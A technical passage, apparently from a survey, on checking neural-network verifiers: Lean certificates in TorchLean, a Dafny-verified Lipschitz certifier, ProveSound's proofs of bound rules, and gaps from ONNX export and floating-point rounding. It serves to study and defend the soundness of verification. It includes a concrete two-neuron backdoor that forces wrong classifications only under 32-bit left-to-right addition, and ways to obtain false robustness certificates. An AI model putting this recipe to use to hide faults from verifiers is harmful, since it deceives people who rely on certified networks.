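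In TorchLean, β is a label that marks a neuron as inactive (−1), undecided (0) or active (1), not the multiplier described in the previous section. Lean accepts "active" only if the neuron's interval contains no negative numbers, and "inactive" only if it contains no positive ones. Once Lean accepts either label, it can replace the ReLU with an exact linear function.

This works when the verifier splits the input box, because a smaller box gives narrower intervals. It fails for many splits on hidden neurons, because these can cut the box diagonally. If b = x1 − x2 and both inputs range from 0 to 1, the smallest box around the half where b ≥ 0 is the whole box. The interval rule still gives [−1, 1] for b, so Lean rejects the label "active". β-CROWN handles such splits with a multiplier that has no equivalent in TorchLean's certificates.

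### What enters from outside verifiers

An outside verifier can supply a file with the following data for each node:

- an interval
- lower and upper bounds that are linear functions of the network's input
- the slopes α for undecided ReLU neurons
- optionally, the labels β

Lean goes through the nodes in order. For each node, it reads the weights from its own store, calculates the linear bounds from those of earlier nodes, and compares the result with the file. It rejects the file if a shape, label or number doesn't match. The search for good slopes happens outside Lean.

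The guide does not mention recalculating the intervals as part of this check. A complete check must also cover the intervals, because a wrong interval can make the upper line for a ReLU invalid. TorchLean can check them separately.

The comparison also allows a small tolerance for numbers that the file stores as rounded decimals. With a tolerance of one millionth, a file could contain a margin of +0.0000005 where Lean calculates −0.0000005. To be safe, the final test of the property has to use Lean's number.

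These files can be large. A network with 784 inputs and 3,072 hidden ReLU neurons has 6,144 hidden values, counting each neuron before and after its activation function. Each value needs two linear functions of 785 numbers each, which makes 9.6 million numbers, or 39 MB at 4 bytes each. The slopes alone would take 12 KB. Since Lean recalculates the linear bounds, the stored copies mainly help to locate a disagreement.

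A second format records only the final boxes of α,β-CROWN's branch-and-bound search. According to TorchLean's *Verification Certificates*, each entry contains a box, the lower bounds that α,β-CROWN computed for it, and a threshold for each bound. Lean checks that the box lies inside the root box and that at least one bound exceeds its threshold. It does not recalculate the bounds, so α,β-CROWN remains in the trusted base.

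The listed checks also do not establish that the boxes cover the root box. The program that writes the file computes the root box from the smallest and largest values of the exported boxes in each dimension. Two boxes [0, 0.4] and [0.6, 1] would therefore produce the root box [0, 1] and pass, although neither covers the gap between them. *TorchLean* describes a stronger kind of certificate, with a coverage check and full bounds for each box, but files in the guide's format do not contain enough data for it.

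### Proved, checked or trusted

The table summarizes the status of each part as the paper and the guide describe it.

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Meaning of the graph | Defined in Lean |
| Translation from a TorchLean program to the graph | Proved for a limited class of programs |
| Interval bounds over real numbers | Proved for the listed operations |
| Linear bounds with given slopes, over real numbers | Proved for some operations |
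| Comparison of a bound file with Lean's own results | Executable check |
| Lower bounds in α,β-CROWN's list of final boxes | Trusted |
| Translation of ONNX and VNN-LIB files | Trusted |
| Agreement between 32-bit hardware and the Lean model | Assumed |

Lean's kernel, a small program that checks proofs, must accept every theorem in TorchLean, but the command that checks a certificate runs as compiled code and prints its verdict. *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, the project's description as of November 2026, states that this verdict means only that the checker accepted the certificate. A Lean proof about a particular network also needs the soundness theorem, with all its conditions met, and kernel-checked evidence that the checker accepted the certificate.

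Lean can provide that evidence in two ways. The kernel can run the checker, which is slow but adds nothing to the trusted base. Lean can also run the checker as compiled code and accept the result, but then users have to trust the compiler and the runtime system too. LeanCert, a separate Lean library for proving numerical bounds, uses compiled code by default but lets users require the kernel for an individual proof. It includes some support for neural network certificates, and its intervals can have exact fractions as endpoints.

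### Floating-point numbers in Lean

Lean's built-in floating-point numbers are fast, but the kernel cannot check proofs about their results, because code outside Lean performs the operations and Lean's logic does not define what they return. TorchLean therefore adds two models of 32-bit arithmetic.

The first model rounds the exact real result of each operation. This makes it easy to prove how errors add up across a graph, but the model leaves out infinities and NaN ("not a number"). The second model, IEEE32Exec, follows the IEEE 754 standard bit by bit and can run inside Lean. TorchLean proves that the two models agree on basic arithmetic as long as no infinity or NaN occurs.

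TorchLean's *Float32 Soundness* explains how to transfer a result from real numbers to the rounding model. If the margin between two classes is at least 0.01 over the real numbers, and rounding changes it by at most 0.002, the margin in the rounding model is at least 0.008. TorchLean also has interval arithmetic based on the bit-level model, with proofs that each operation's interval contains the real-number result. A checker could use this arithmetic to get sound bounds without exact fractions.

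These proofs do not cover physical processors. Real systems may replace very small numbers with zero, combine a multiplication and an addition into one rounded step, or add numbers in a different order. TorchLean explicitly assumes that the hardware agrees with IEEE32Exec, and this assumption appears in any theorem that depends on it. Exponentials and similar functions need further assumptions, because IEEE 754 does not fix their results and software libraries differ. TorchLean can get tight bounds on these functions by calling the outside library Arb/FLINT, which users then have to trust.

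The November version handles rounding with a separate library, FloatLib. It includes a command that reads the Lean code of an operation and proves a bound on its rounding error for every IEEE format. The project also has a rounding-error theorem for a transformer block, given bounds on the block's weights and on the exact values inside it.

The bit-level model runs very slowly. In one experiment, TorchLean's developers refined a neural controller of width 100 by searching for inputs that violated a stability condition. The search used ten candidate inputs and one gradient step. PyTorch took about 0.015 seconds, and TorchLean with IEEE32Exec took about 1,212 seconds, roughly 80,000 times as long.

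### The experiments

The main test used 30 queries about the digit classifiers in MNIST_FC. A Python script converted the ONNX and VNN-LIB files, and Lean then computed bounds without splitting the queries. The times appear to be totals for all 30 queries.

| Where the bounds were computed | Method | Properties proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | Intervals | 0 of 30 | 6.05 s |
| Lean | CROWN, aimed at the property | 6 of 30 | 22.60 s |
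| Lean | CROWN with imported slopes α | 6 of 30 | 14.21 s |
| Outside program, processor | α-CROWN | 13 of 30 | 8.39 s |
| Outside program, graphics processor | α-CROWN | 13 of 30 | 7.67 s |

An example from the guide shows why intervals can fail even on an easy property. If one class scores x and another scores x − 0.1, the first always leads by 0.1. For x between 0 and 1, separate intervals allow the first score to be 0 while the second is 0.9. Bounding the difference directly makes x cancel and gives the correct margin.

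The outside program proved at least seven properties that Lean did not. Those results count as checked only after Lean has recalculated the bounds behind them. Importing better slopes saved time but did not increase the number of properties proved. *TorchLean* suggests that further progress needs case splits or better bounds on the hidden neurons.

The paper calls the Lean results "Lean-verified", which is stronger than the experiment supports. These runs used Lean's built-in double-precision numbers, while the soundness theorems are about real numbers. No theorem connects the two here, so a rounding error could in principle produce a false proof. The results are checks run by a program whose method has been proved sound for some operations.

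Another experiment used a linear classifier with 64 inputs and ten classes. It classified 349 of 360 test images correctly, and Lean certified 318 of the 360 as robust when each input could change by up to 0.02. A check took 0.032 milliseconds on average and at most 0.057. These times are a poor guide to how long checks would take on deeper networks, because a linear classifier needs no relaxation or splits.

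TorchLean can also bound a network's derivatives, which Marabou's certificates do not cover. The paper applies this to networks that approximate solutions of differential equations, such as Burgers' equation for fluid flow. Lean bounds the network and its derivatives over a region, then uses these bounds to calculate the most by which the network could fail to satisfy the equation there.

### What users still have to trust

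Every theorem in TorchLean relies on Lean's kernel and on definitions that state what the user intends. Running a check also relies on Lean's compiler, its runtime system, the code that reads the certificate and, in the benchmark test, the processor's floating-point arithmetic.

The import step matters most for networks trained elsewhere. For the competition files, users must trust the Python script that converts the ONNX network's structure and weights to a simpler format. The November version can also capture a graph directly from a PyTorch or JAX program and check its structure and types. TorchLean states that these checks do not prove that the graph matches the Python program.

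The proofs do not cover GPU code either. In the May version, Lean called GPU routines written in CUDA, and the November version uses LibTorch, PyTorch's C++ library. TorchLean includes a proof that FlashAttention, a fast way of computing a transformer's attention layers, gives the same mathematical result as the standard formula, but the proof does not cover the GPU code that implements it. This gap does not affect bounds that Lean recalculates, but if the deployed network runs on a GPU, users have to trust the GPU code or test it separately.

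### Other work in theorem provers

alabsystems' *ny* takes a different route from TorchLean. It is a verifier written in Rust that recomputes CROWN bounds in exact fractions and writes them as certificates with Farkas multipliers. The format supports fully connected ReLU networks with up to 8,192 hidden neurons. A separate program called Clean checks the certificates, and Lean proofs cover the mathematical lemmas behind them.

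Its introductory example is a network that computes |x| for x between −1 and 1, with the claim that the output stays below 2. The upper bounds on ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) are the lines 0.5·x + 0.5 and −0.5·x + 0.5. They add up to 1, which proves the claim. This certificate covers the whole input range with one bound and no search tree. The project describes ny as research software under development. Competition mode turns certificates off to prove more properties.

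The project also reports Lean-checked proofs for all 50 UNSAT answers on the SAT ReLU benchmark, where each network encodes a logic formula. A logic solver refutes the formula, and a proof checker in Lean confirms the refutation. Users still need a reason to believe that the formula matches the network. For five of nine control systems in CERSYVE, a Lean proof by induction extends ny's single-step result to any number of time steps, assuming the single-step result is correct.

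Researchers have also represented networks in other theorem provers. *TorchLean* cites work by Brucker and Stell (2023), who developed tools for importing networks into Isabelle/HOL and proving their properties. Aleksandrov and Völlinger (2023) formalized piecewise linear activation functions in Rocq, then called Coq. In 2025, they and Gummersbach published a formally verified converter for importing networks into Rocq, a step that TorchLean leaves to unverified Python code.

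## Proving the verifier correct instead of checking each answer

Users would not need certificates if someone had proved the verifier correct. Each UNSAT answer would then be as reliable as one with an accepted certificate, and there would be nothing to store or check. Desmartin and colleagues consider such a proof nearly infeasible for a mature verifier, which is a complex library that runs on several platforms. Cordeiro and colleagues add that developers optimise verifiers for speed, which makes them harder to prove correct.

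Two research groups have partly worked around this problem. One wrote a much simpler robustness tool and proved its code correct. The other proved the correctness of the mathematical rules that existing verifiers use, but not of the code that applies them.

### Bounding how fast the output can change

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes a program that certifies robustness without any search. It uses a Lipschitz bound, which is an upper limit on how fast the network's scores can change as the input changes. The program measures straight-line distance, so the allowed inputs form a ball around the original input instead of a box.

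Suppose class j has the highest score and i is another class. The program computes a number L such that j's lead over i changes by at most L per unit of distance. Within a distance ε, the lead can shrink by at most ε·L. The classification is therefore robust if j's lead over every other class is greater than ε times the L for that class.

To find L, the program computes the largest factor by which each layer can stretch the distance between two points. For a weight matrix, this factor is called the operator norm. ReLU never moves two points further apart, so the program can ignore it. The program multiplies together the operator norms of all the layers except the last, then multiplies the result by the length of the difference between the last layer's weights for j and for i.

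The running example has only one output, but the same calculation applies. The weights (1, −1) have operator norm √2, the weight −2 has norm 2, and the output weight is 1, so L is about 2.83. At the centre of the input box, (2.5, 0), y is 0. The Lipschitz bound shows that y stays below 0.25 within a distance of 0.088, but the corners of the box are 1.12 away. The method therefore fails to prove a property that plain intervals prove immediately, because the calculation of L does not use the fact that the second neuron is always inactive in the box.

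### Overestimating the operator norm on purpose

Programs can only approximate operator norms. The usual method, power iteration, approaches the true value from below, so it can return a number that is too small and lead to a false claim of robustness. Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration, which approaches the value from above.

Gram iteration repeatedly replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, which squares the operator norm. After n steps, the program computes the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), which is never smaller than the operator norm. It then takes the square root n times, which shrinks the overestimate. For the 2 by 2 identity matrix, whose operator norm is 1, the resulting bound is 1.414 with no steps, 1.189 after one and 1.0002 after eleven.

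To keep the numbers manageable, the program rescales the matrix at each step and cuts its entries to 16 decimal places. It tracks the error this causes and adds it to the bound. It also rounds square roots up.

### What the Dafny proof covers

Tobler and colleagues wrote the program in Dafny. In this language, programmers state what each function requires and guarantees, and a built-in verifier proves that the code meets these specifications. They proved that Gram iteration never returns less than the operator norm, that the resulting L is a valid bound, and that the final test certifies an output only if every input producing that output is robust. Dafny compiles its real numbers to exact fractions, so the program's own arithmetic cannot cause a false result.

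The proof assumes a few standard facts of linear algebra, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Users also have to trust Dafny, its compiler and the code that reads the weights. The theorem applies to a network that computes with real numbers, but *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports false certificates for networks that run in floating point.

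The work also revealed errors in an earlier, unverified program by Klas Leino and colleagues that uses the same approach:

- To avoid dividing by zero, the program added 10^−9 to the length of a vector before dividing by it. With small weights, this made L too small.
- If all the classes had equal scores, the program certified the output as robust at any distance.
- For extremely small weights, rounding made L zero.

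Tobler and colleagues exploited the first error with an ordinary digit classifier. They repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last, which leaves the network's function essentially unchanged. The program then certified 98.42% of the 10,000 test images as correctly classified and robust at a distance of 1.58. The researchers found violations for 8,682 of those images.

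### Accuracy and running time

The verified program supports only fully connected ReLU networks without biases. Tobler and colleagues tested it on classifiers of handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). They trained all three with a method by Leino and colleagues that keeps L small. The last column gives the share of test images that the network classified correctly and the program certified.

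| Dataset | Hidden neurons | Accuracy | Distance ε | Time to compute L | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,024 | 98.4% | 0.3 | 17 min | 95.40% |
| Fashion MNIST | 1,664 | 89.1% | 0.25 | 20 min | 79.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,536 | 57.7% | 0.141 | 19 h | 35.95% |

The program computes the bounds once per network. After that, certifying an output takes about 8 milliseconds, whatever the size of the network. The verified program's certified accuracy is at most 0.22 percentage points below that of the unverified program on the same networks.

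The restriction to simple networks lowers the result much more. The best unverified result for CIFAR-10 at the same distance is 78.1%, from a more advanced kind of network. The method would probably also certify far less on networks trained in the usual way, because ordinary training doesn't keep L small.

The distances are also smaller than they look. If each of an MNIST image's 784 pixels can change by up to δ, the possible images form a box whose corners are a Euclidean distance of 28·δ from the original. A ball of radius 0.3 therefore contains the whole box only if δ is at most about 0.011, which is fewer than three of the 255 grey levels.

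### Proving the rules of existing verifiers

*ConstraintFlow* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2024) introduced a small language for writing the rules that bound-propagation verifiers apply to each operation in a network. A full set of rules takes tens of lines, compared with thousands in existing libraries. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) gave the language a formal meaning and presented ProveSound, a tool that automatically proves the rules sound.

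The main example is DeepPoly, a method closely related to CROWN. For each neuron it keeps two numbers and two linear expressions, one of each as a lower bound and one as an upper bound. The user first states what these mean, which is that the neuron's value always lies between them. The rule for a ReLU with input b between l and u has three cases:

- If l is positive, the output has the same numerical bounds as b, and both expressions are b.
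- If u is negative, all four bounds are 0.
- Otherwise, the numerical bounds are 0 and u, the lower expression is 0, and the upper expression is u·(b − l)/(u − l), the top edge of the triangle from the first section.

To prove a rule, ProveSound uses the SMT solver Z3 to search for values where the bounds on the inputs are correct but a new bound is wrong. If none exist, the rule is sound. If a programmer had typed b + l instead of b − l in the last case, Z3 could return l = −1, u = 1 and b = 1, where the ReLU outputs 1 but the rule's upper bound is 0.

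A verifier has to work for every network, but Z3 cannot check infinitely many networks one by one. ProveSound therefore represents only the neuron being computed and the neurons that the rule uses. Their values, weights and bounds are all unknowns, and ProveSound assumes nothing about the rest of the network. As in TorchLean's soundness proof, if every rule is sound, the final bounds are correct for any number of layers. The proof needs a limit on layer size, which was 2,048 neurons for fully connected layers in the main tests.

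Some rules contain loops. For example, DeepPoly bounds a weighted sum by substituting backwards through the layers, as α,β-CROWN does, in a number of steps that depends on the network. The user must supply a condition that holds throughout the loop, such as the expression never exceeding the neuron's value. Z3 proves that the condition holds at the start and that each step preserves it. If the condition is too weak, ProveSound may reject a sound rule.

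### What ProveSound finds, and how quickly

Singh and colleagues applied ProveSound to seven existing methods, including DeepPoly, CROWN and several based on zonotopes. To test whether it detects errors, they planted random bugs in the rules. The experiment shows that ProveSound can find mistakes in formulas, but because the bugs were planted, it doesn't show how common such mistakes are in real verifiers. The table gives the times for the DeepPoly and CROWN rules.

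| Operation | Proving the correct rule | Finding a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.5 s | 0.07 s |
| Multiplication | 2.1 s | 0.13 s |
| Average pooling, up to 10 neurons | 0.4 s | 0.13 s |
| Max-pooling, up to 10 neurons | 197 s | 1,396 s |
| Fully connected layer, up to 2,048 neurons | 890 s | 9.8 s |

This work is done only once for each version of a rule. TorchLean's soundness theorems in Lean serve a similar purpose, but people have to write the proofs.

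ProveSound can also prove a family of rules at once. For an undecided ReLU, Singh and colleagues replaced the fixed lower expression with a multiple of b that can have any slope from 0 to 1, the same range as α in α,β-CROWN. A verifier can then choose slopes in that range by any method without a new proof.

The evaluation does not cover the sigmoid or tanh, for which the proof problem may be undecidable. Users also have to trust the definitions of the operations. The paper's formula for the activation function HardSwish has "min" where it needs "max", so it gives 0 instead of 3 at x = 3. This looks like a misprint, because the rule printed with it fits the correct function. But if Z3 received the wrong definition, it would prove the rule for the wrong function.

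### The gap between the rules and the code

ProveSound does not verify the optimised code in α,β-CROWN or any other existing verifier. Singh and colleagues explain that libraries such as auto_LiRPA are too large and use too many low-level programming techniques for a tool like Dafny to verify. A programmer can still implement a proved rule incorrectly. The proofs also use real numbers, so they do not cover rounding.

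ProveSound would probably have missed the average-pooling error in auto_LiRPA. Its rule starts from the list of neurons in one window and bounds their average. The library moved the window by the wrong distance, and that distance determines which neurons are on the list. ProveSound also does not check the branch-and-bound search, so it would not detect a verifier that skipped cases.

Generating the code from the rules is one way to narrow the gap. ConstraintFlow rules describe a single neuron, while fast verifiers process whole layers. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) presents a compiler that turns the rules into code for whole layers. Users would then have to trust the compiler instead of handwritten code, unless someone proved the compiler correct.

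### Comparing the costs

Once a verifier has been proved correct, each further query takes only its normal running time. For the MNIST network, the program by Tobler and colleagues needs 17 minutes to compute the bounds and about 80 seconds to test 10,000 outputs. Certificates add storage and checking time to every query. Even after minimization, an average ACAS Xu certificate from Marabou would take up about 0.26 GB, at the 605 numbers per vector estimated earlier, and takes about 8 seconds to check. Storing 10,000 such certificates would require about 2.6 TB, and checking them would take about 22 hours. The two tools solve different problems on different networks, so these figures only show how time and storage grow with the number of queries.

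Tobler and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a program correct takes about ten times as much effort as writing it. Developers also have to redo the affected parts of the proof whenever they change the verifier's code. Murray's later certifier illustrates the problem, because he proved its theory in the theorem prover Rocq but the program that runs is unverified Python.

With certificates, developers can change how the verifier searches, chooses splits or uses the hardware without affecting the checker. They are less free to add new kinds of reasoning. PICID, for example, does not propagate bounds through the whole network. Some other changes to the verifier may also require changes to the checker. When Marabou stopped adding equations at each split, the Imandra checker and its proof had to change too.

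Certificates also help when the person who needs the evidence did not run the verifier. That person can check a certificate even if they don't trust its supplier. A verified program leaves no such evidence, so they would have to run it again or trust the supplier's report that it ran.

### Are mature verifiers too large and too changeable to prove correct?

Neither system refutes the argument about size. Tobler and colleagues chose a method simple enough to prove correct instead of verifying a mature verifier. Their method handles a narrow class of networks and cannot settle every query. They liken their approach to verifying a checker instead of a complex algorithm. Singh and colleagues cover methods that leading verifiers use, but their proofs leave out the code. Nobody has yet proved the full code of a verifier like α,β-CROWN correct.

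The argument about change is weaker, because repeating the proof after a change can be quick, at least for rules. Singh and colleagues point out that developers often modify a published method to make it faster, and the original proof on paper does not cover the modified version. They wrote rules for two such variants of DeepPoly, one based on an existing implementation that reuses earlier bounds. ProveSound proved each variant's rules for fully connected layers, max-pooling and ReLU in under 3 seconds per rule.

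Proved rules could also make certificates easier to trust. A checker for the α and β certificates described earlier would need the same rules for linear bounds as the verifier, but none of the verifier's code for searching or choosing slopes. ProveSound could prove many of those rules sound, and a tool like Dafny could then prove that the much smaller program applies them correctly.

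## From the certificate to the deployed network

A certificate proves that a list of equations and bounds has no solution, but users want to know how a program in a car or an aircraft will behave. Several translations separate that program from the equations, and an error in any of them can produce a valid certificate for the wrong network.

### One network's path to the certificate

Suppose a developer trains the running example in PyTorch with a batch normalization layer after the first weighted sum. In use, such a layer subtracts a stored mean from its input, divides by the square root of a stored variance plus a small constant, multiplies by a learned number and adds another. Here the weighted sum is 2·x1 − 2·x2, the mean is 0, the square root is 2 and the learned numbers are 1 and 0. The result is x1 − x2, the same b1 as before. The network reaches the certificate in five steps:

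1. PyTorch exports the network to an ONNX file, which lists the operators in order (weighted sum, normalization, ReLU, weighted sum, ReLU) and stores their weights.
2. The verifier's parser reads this file and builds its own copy of the network.
3. The verifier merges the normalization into the weighted sum before it, which turns the weights 2 and −2 into 1 and −1.
4. The verifier reads the VNN-LIB file, which supplies the bounds on x1, x2 and y.
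5. The verifier writes out the constraints, including x1 − x2 − b1 = 0.

Marabou also preprocesses the query at this point without recording a proof, as described earlier.

The parser has to interpret each operator correctly, but the ONNX documentation often doesn't fully specify what an operator does. Cordeiro and colleagues found that it described convolution in one sentence, with no mathematical definition. For details of other operators, it refers readers to libraries such as NumPy and PyTorch. A working group formed in 2024 is defining a subset of ONNX for safety-related systems, but it had announced no release date when *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) described its work.

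Well-documented features can also cause errors. One ONNX operator for weighted sums has a flag for transposing the weight matrix. A parser that ignores the flag builds a different network, and if the matrix is square, the shapes still fit, so no error appears.

### What a checker can redo

| Step | Can a checker redo it? |
|---|---|
| Export from PyTorch to ONNX | No |
| Reading the ONNX file | Yes, with its own parser |
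| Choosing the meaning of each operator | Only by adopting one interpretation |
| Merging layers | Yes |
| Reading the property file | Yes |
| Writing out the constraints | Yes |
| Tightening bounds before the search | Yes, by recomputing them or checking a recorded proof |
| Treating the network's numbers as real numbers | No, the proof itself has to account for rounding |

APTPchecker already starts from the original network file, which it reads with its own code.

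Merging a normalization layer takes one multiplication per weight, but the multiplier contains a square root that is usually irrational, so a checker that works with fractions cannot store the merged weight exactly. It can use upper and lower bounds instead. If the variance plus the constant is 2, the layer multiplies by 1/√2. The checker can confirm that this factor lies between 0.7071 and 0.7072 by squaring both numbers and comparing the results with 1/2. The bounds differ by 0.0001 and the weighted sum 2·x1 − 2·x2 is at most 8, so the uncertainty in b1 is at most 0.0008.

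The export matters less if the deployed system runs the ONNX file, because the verifier analysed that same file. Roy and colleagues give this as the reason for keeping the network in a separate file from the property. If the system runs the PyTorch program instead, the developer can compare the two versions on sample inputs, but this does not show that they agree on other inputs. TorchLean avoids the export for networks written in Lean by using the same graph to run the network and to prove properties of it.

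### The order of additions

The certificates for Marabou and APTP treat the network's numbers as real numbers, while a deployed network usually computes with 32-bit floating-point numbers. Near 100,000,000, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000. Therefore, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1.

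An ONNX file specifies which products to add but not the order. Libraries and processors add them in different orders for speed, so the same file can produce different outputs on different machines. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* concludes that formats such as ONNX lack the detail needed to verify an implementation.

Rounding can make a property false even for inputs of ordinary size. In exact arithmetic, the SoftSign activation function, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. A certificate that SoftSign never decreases would therefore be wrong for the program, even though it is correct for real numbers.

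Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) exploit such differences in *No soundness in the real world*. According to Murray, they plant backdoors triggered by the environment in which the network runs, such as its order of additions or its precision. In the earlier attack on MIPVerify's arithmetic, the trigger was a particular input.

A simple backdoor of this type needs two extra neurons. The first computes g = 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000. The second computes ReLU(1 − g) and feeds into a wrong class with a very large weight. Over the real numbers, g is 1 and the second neuron outputs 0. It then has no effect, so a certificate of robustness over the real numbers can be correct. On a device that adds from left to right in 32-bit floating point, g is 0, the second neuron outputs 1, and the network chooses the wrong class for every input. A developer who tests the network in 64-bit floating point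 would see nothing unusual, because g is then 1 regardless of the order of addition.

Outward rounding in the checker does not solve this problem, because it accounts only for the checker's own rounding errors, and the device may add in another order or with less precision. For example, a checker that works in 64 bits, or that cancels the two large numbers first, gets the interval [1, 1] for g, which contains the exact value but not the 0 that the device computes.

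### Including the network's rounding in the proof

A proof about the running network has to include its rounding errors. If no number becomes too large or too close to zero for the 32-bit format, each operation has a relative error of at most 2^−24, or about 6 × 10^−8. In the calculation (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000, this bound allows the addition to be off by about 6. The final result can then be anywhere from about −5 to 7, a range that includes both the exact result, 1, and the 32-bit result, 0.

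Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP*, build a verifier called FMIPVerify on this idea. They enclose the floating-point calculations of a ReLU network in intervals of real numbers and describe the resulting network exactly as a mixed-integer linear program. If the program has no solution, no floating-point execution within those intervals violates robustness. They report that FMIPVerify is significantly better than MIPVerify at verifying floating-point networks. However, the approach limits the size of the problems it can handle. According to Murray, they tested it on images reduced to 7 by 7 pixels, with networks about a tenth the size of those in his own tests. If the solver uses floating-point numbers, users also have to trust its arithmetic.

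Marabou's certificate format could include similar constraints. The equation x1 − x2 − b1 = 0 would become x1 − x2 + r − b1 = 0, where r is the rounding error. Since b1 is at most 4 in the running example, r lies between about −2.4 × 10^−7 and 2.4 × 10^−7. The other weighted sum needs no such term, because doubling a floating-point number and changing its sign are exact here. The earlier certificate for this network multiplies the equation for b1 by zero, so it remains valid with r included.

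In larger networks, each weighted sum would need its own error bound. For a sum of n products in 32-bit arithmetic, the error is at most about n · 2^−24 times the sum of the products' absolute values, whatever order the computer adds them in. With 784 products, the bound is about 0.005% of that sum. To calculate it, the checker would need proved bounds on the neurons' values, and errors from earlier layers would carry into later ones.

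### Lipschitz certificates for 32-bit networks

Murray accounts for rounding by adding an error term at the end of the calculation. The robustness test by Tobler and colleagues requires the leading class to be ahead by more than ε·L, where ε is the allowed distance and L is an upper bound on how fast the lead can change. Murray's test requires it to be ahead by more than ε·L + E, where E covers the rounding error at the original input and the largest rounding error at any other input within ε. A larger L would not work instead, because rounding can make the outputs for two inputs differ by a fixed amount, however close the inputs are.

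He first checked whether the slack in the original test already made up for rounding. On three normally trained image classifiers, he found false certificates only at distances between about 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6. He found none at the distances Tobler and colleagues had used.

Murray then altered the networks. In the digit classifier, he added 1,000,000 to the input of every neuron in the last hidden layer and adjusted the output layer to cancel it. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the verified certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a distance of 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found an image within that distance that the 32-bit network classified differently. A similar change to the colour-photograph classifier, using 4,000,000, produced 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of those issued. Murray's new certifier rejected every certificate he had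 refuted, and certified nothing on the altered networks at these distances.

The table gives the percentage of test inputs that each unaltered network classified correctly and the certifier also certified. The last column uses an additional 64-bit run of the network to measure the actual sizes of the values and rounding errors.

| Network | Real arithmetic | 32-bit, worst-case bounds | 32-bit, with measurements |
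|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| Characters (EMNIST-ByClass) | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
| Particle physics (HIGGS-1024) | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |

The photograph classifier loses the most, although its hidden layers are the same sizes as the character classifier's. Murray attributes this to the task. The bound on rounding errors grows with the length of the input vector, and photographs have long vectors compared with the small distance to be certified.

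Accounting for rounding adds little computing time. Certifying an image takes 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop, after an initial calculation of up to 91 seconds for each image network. Murray reduced that calculation for the photograph classifier from tens of hours to 19.5 seconds by running most of it in 64-bit arithmetic and adding a proved bound on the rounding error.

ERAN, an older verifier that propagates bounds and also accounts for rounding, did much worse in 32 bits. Its graphics-processor version verified 41.26% of the photographs under real arithmetic but 0.02% in its 32-bit mode. ERAN adds a rounding term for every product, and these terms accumulate through the layers. In 64 bits, both tools lost no certified images to rounding, and in 16 bits they could certify none.

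Users must trust Murray's unverified Python program and assume that the network runs in standard floating-point arithmetic. He found that TensorFlow breaks this assumption by replacing very small 32-bit and 64-bit numbers with zero, with no supported way to turn this off. An extension of the theory covers this behaviour, but its proof is only on paper. The theory also excludes fused operators, special hardware routines and normalization layers that the runtime executes separately. A certificate for the running example with merged weights would therefore not cover a device that still divides by 2 in a separate step.

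### Verifying the network's code

A network written as a C program specifies more of the calculation than an ONNX file does, and general software verifiers can already analyse floating-point C code. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tests eight such verifiers on 912 programs, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, each verifier answered correctly for 11% of the programs and incorrectly for 3%.

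The verifiers could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Functions such as tanh caused further problems because the C standard library does not specify how to compute them. Giving the verifiers explicit code for these functions helped little. For now, proofs about the exact code are available only for very small networks.

### What VNN-LIB 2.0 fixes

The original VNN-LIB format had no formal grammar, so developers wrote parsers that accepted incompatible variants. It also did not specify whether a query was about real or floating-point numbers. Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced a new version with a formal grammar and a formal semantics, which is an exact definition of what each query means. After a line giving the version number, the query for the running example could look like this:

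```
(declare-network example
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] 2.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 3.0))
(assert (>= X[1] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (>= Y[0] 0.25))
```

The type `real` explicitly allows the verifier to treat the network as a function over real numbers. With `float32`, the query is about the 32-bit network, and a verifier that ignores rounding does not answer it soundly. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT and CORA among the verifiers that assume real arithmetic, so their UNSAT answers apply to the `real` version of the query.

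The new format can also express properties that involve several networks. With the old format, users had to merge the networks into a single ONNX file before verification, and this was not the file they deployed. A query can now declare two networks and specify that they are the same file or have the same structure with different weights, so a verifier can share bounds between them.

Roy and colleagues formalised the standard in the theorem prover Agda. Others can use the formalisation to prove that a verifier, or a program that writes queries, handles queries correctly. A proof that the constraints in a certificate match the property file could start from the same definitions.

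ONNX still has no formal semantics, so the VNN-LIB 2.0 standard relies on a separate definition of the function a network computes. It specifies what a query means once that function is known, but cannot establish that a parser has read the ONNX file correctly.

Some risks of the old format remain. Users still have to negate the property and write long lists of bounds, or trust a program such as Vehicle to do it. The standard also matches a query's inputs to the network's inputs by order. If a network has two inputs of the same shape and an export swaps them, the types still match but the query restricts the wrong input.

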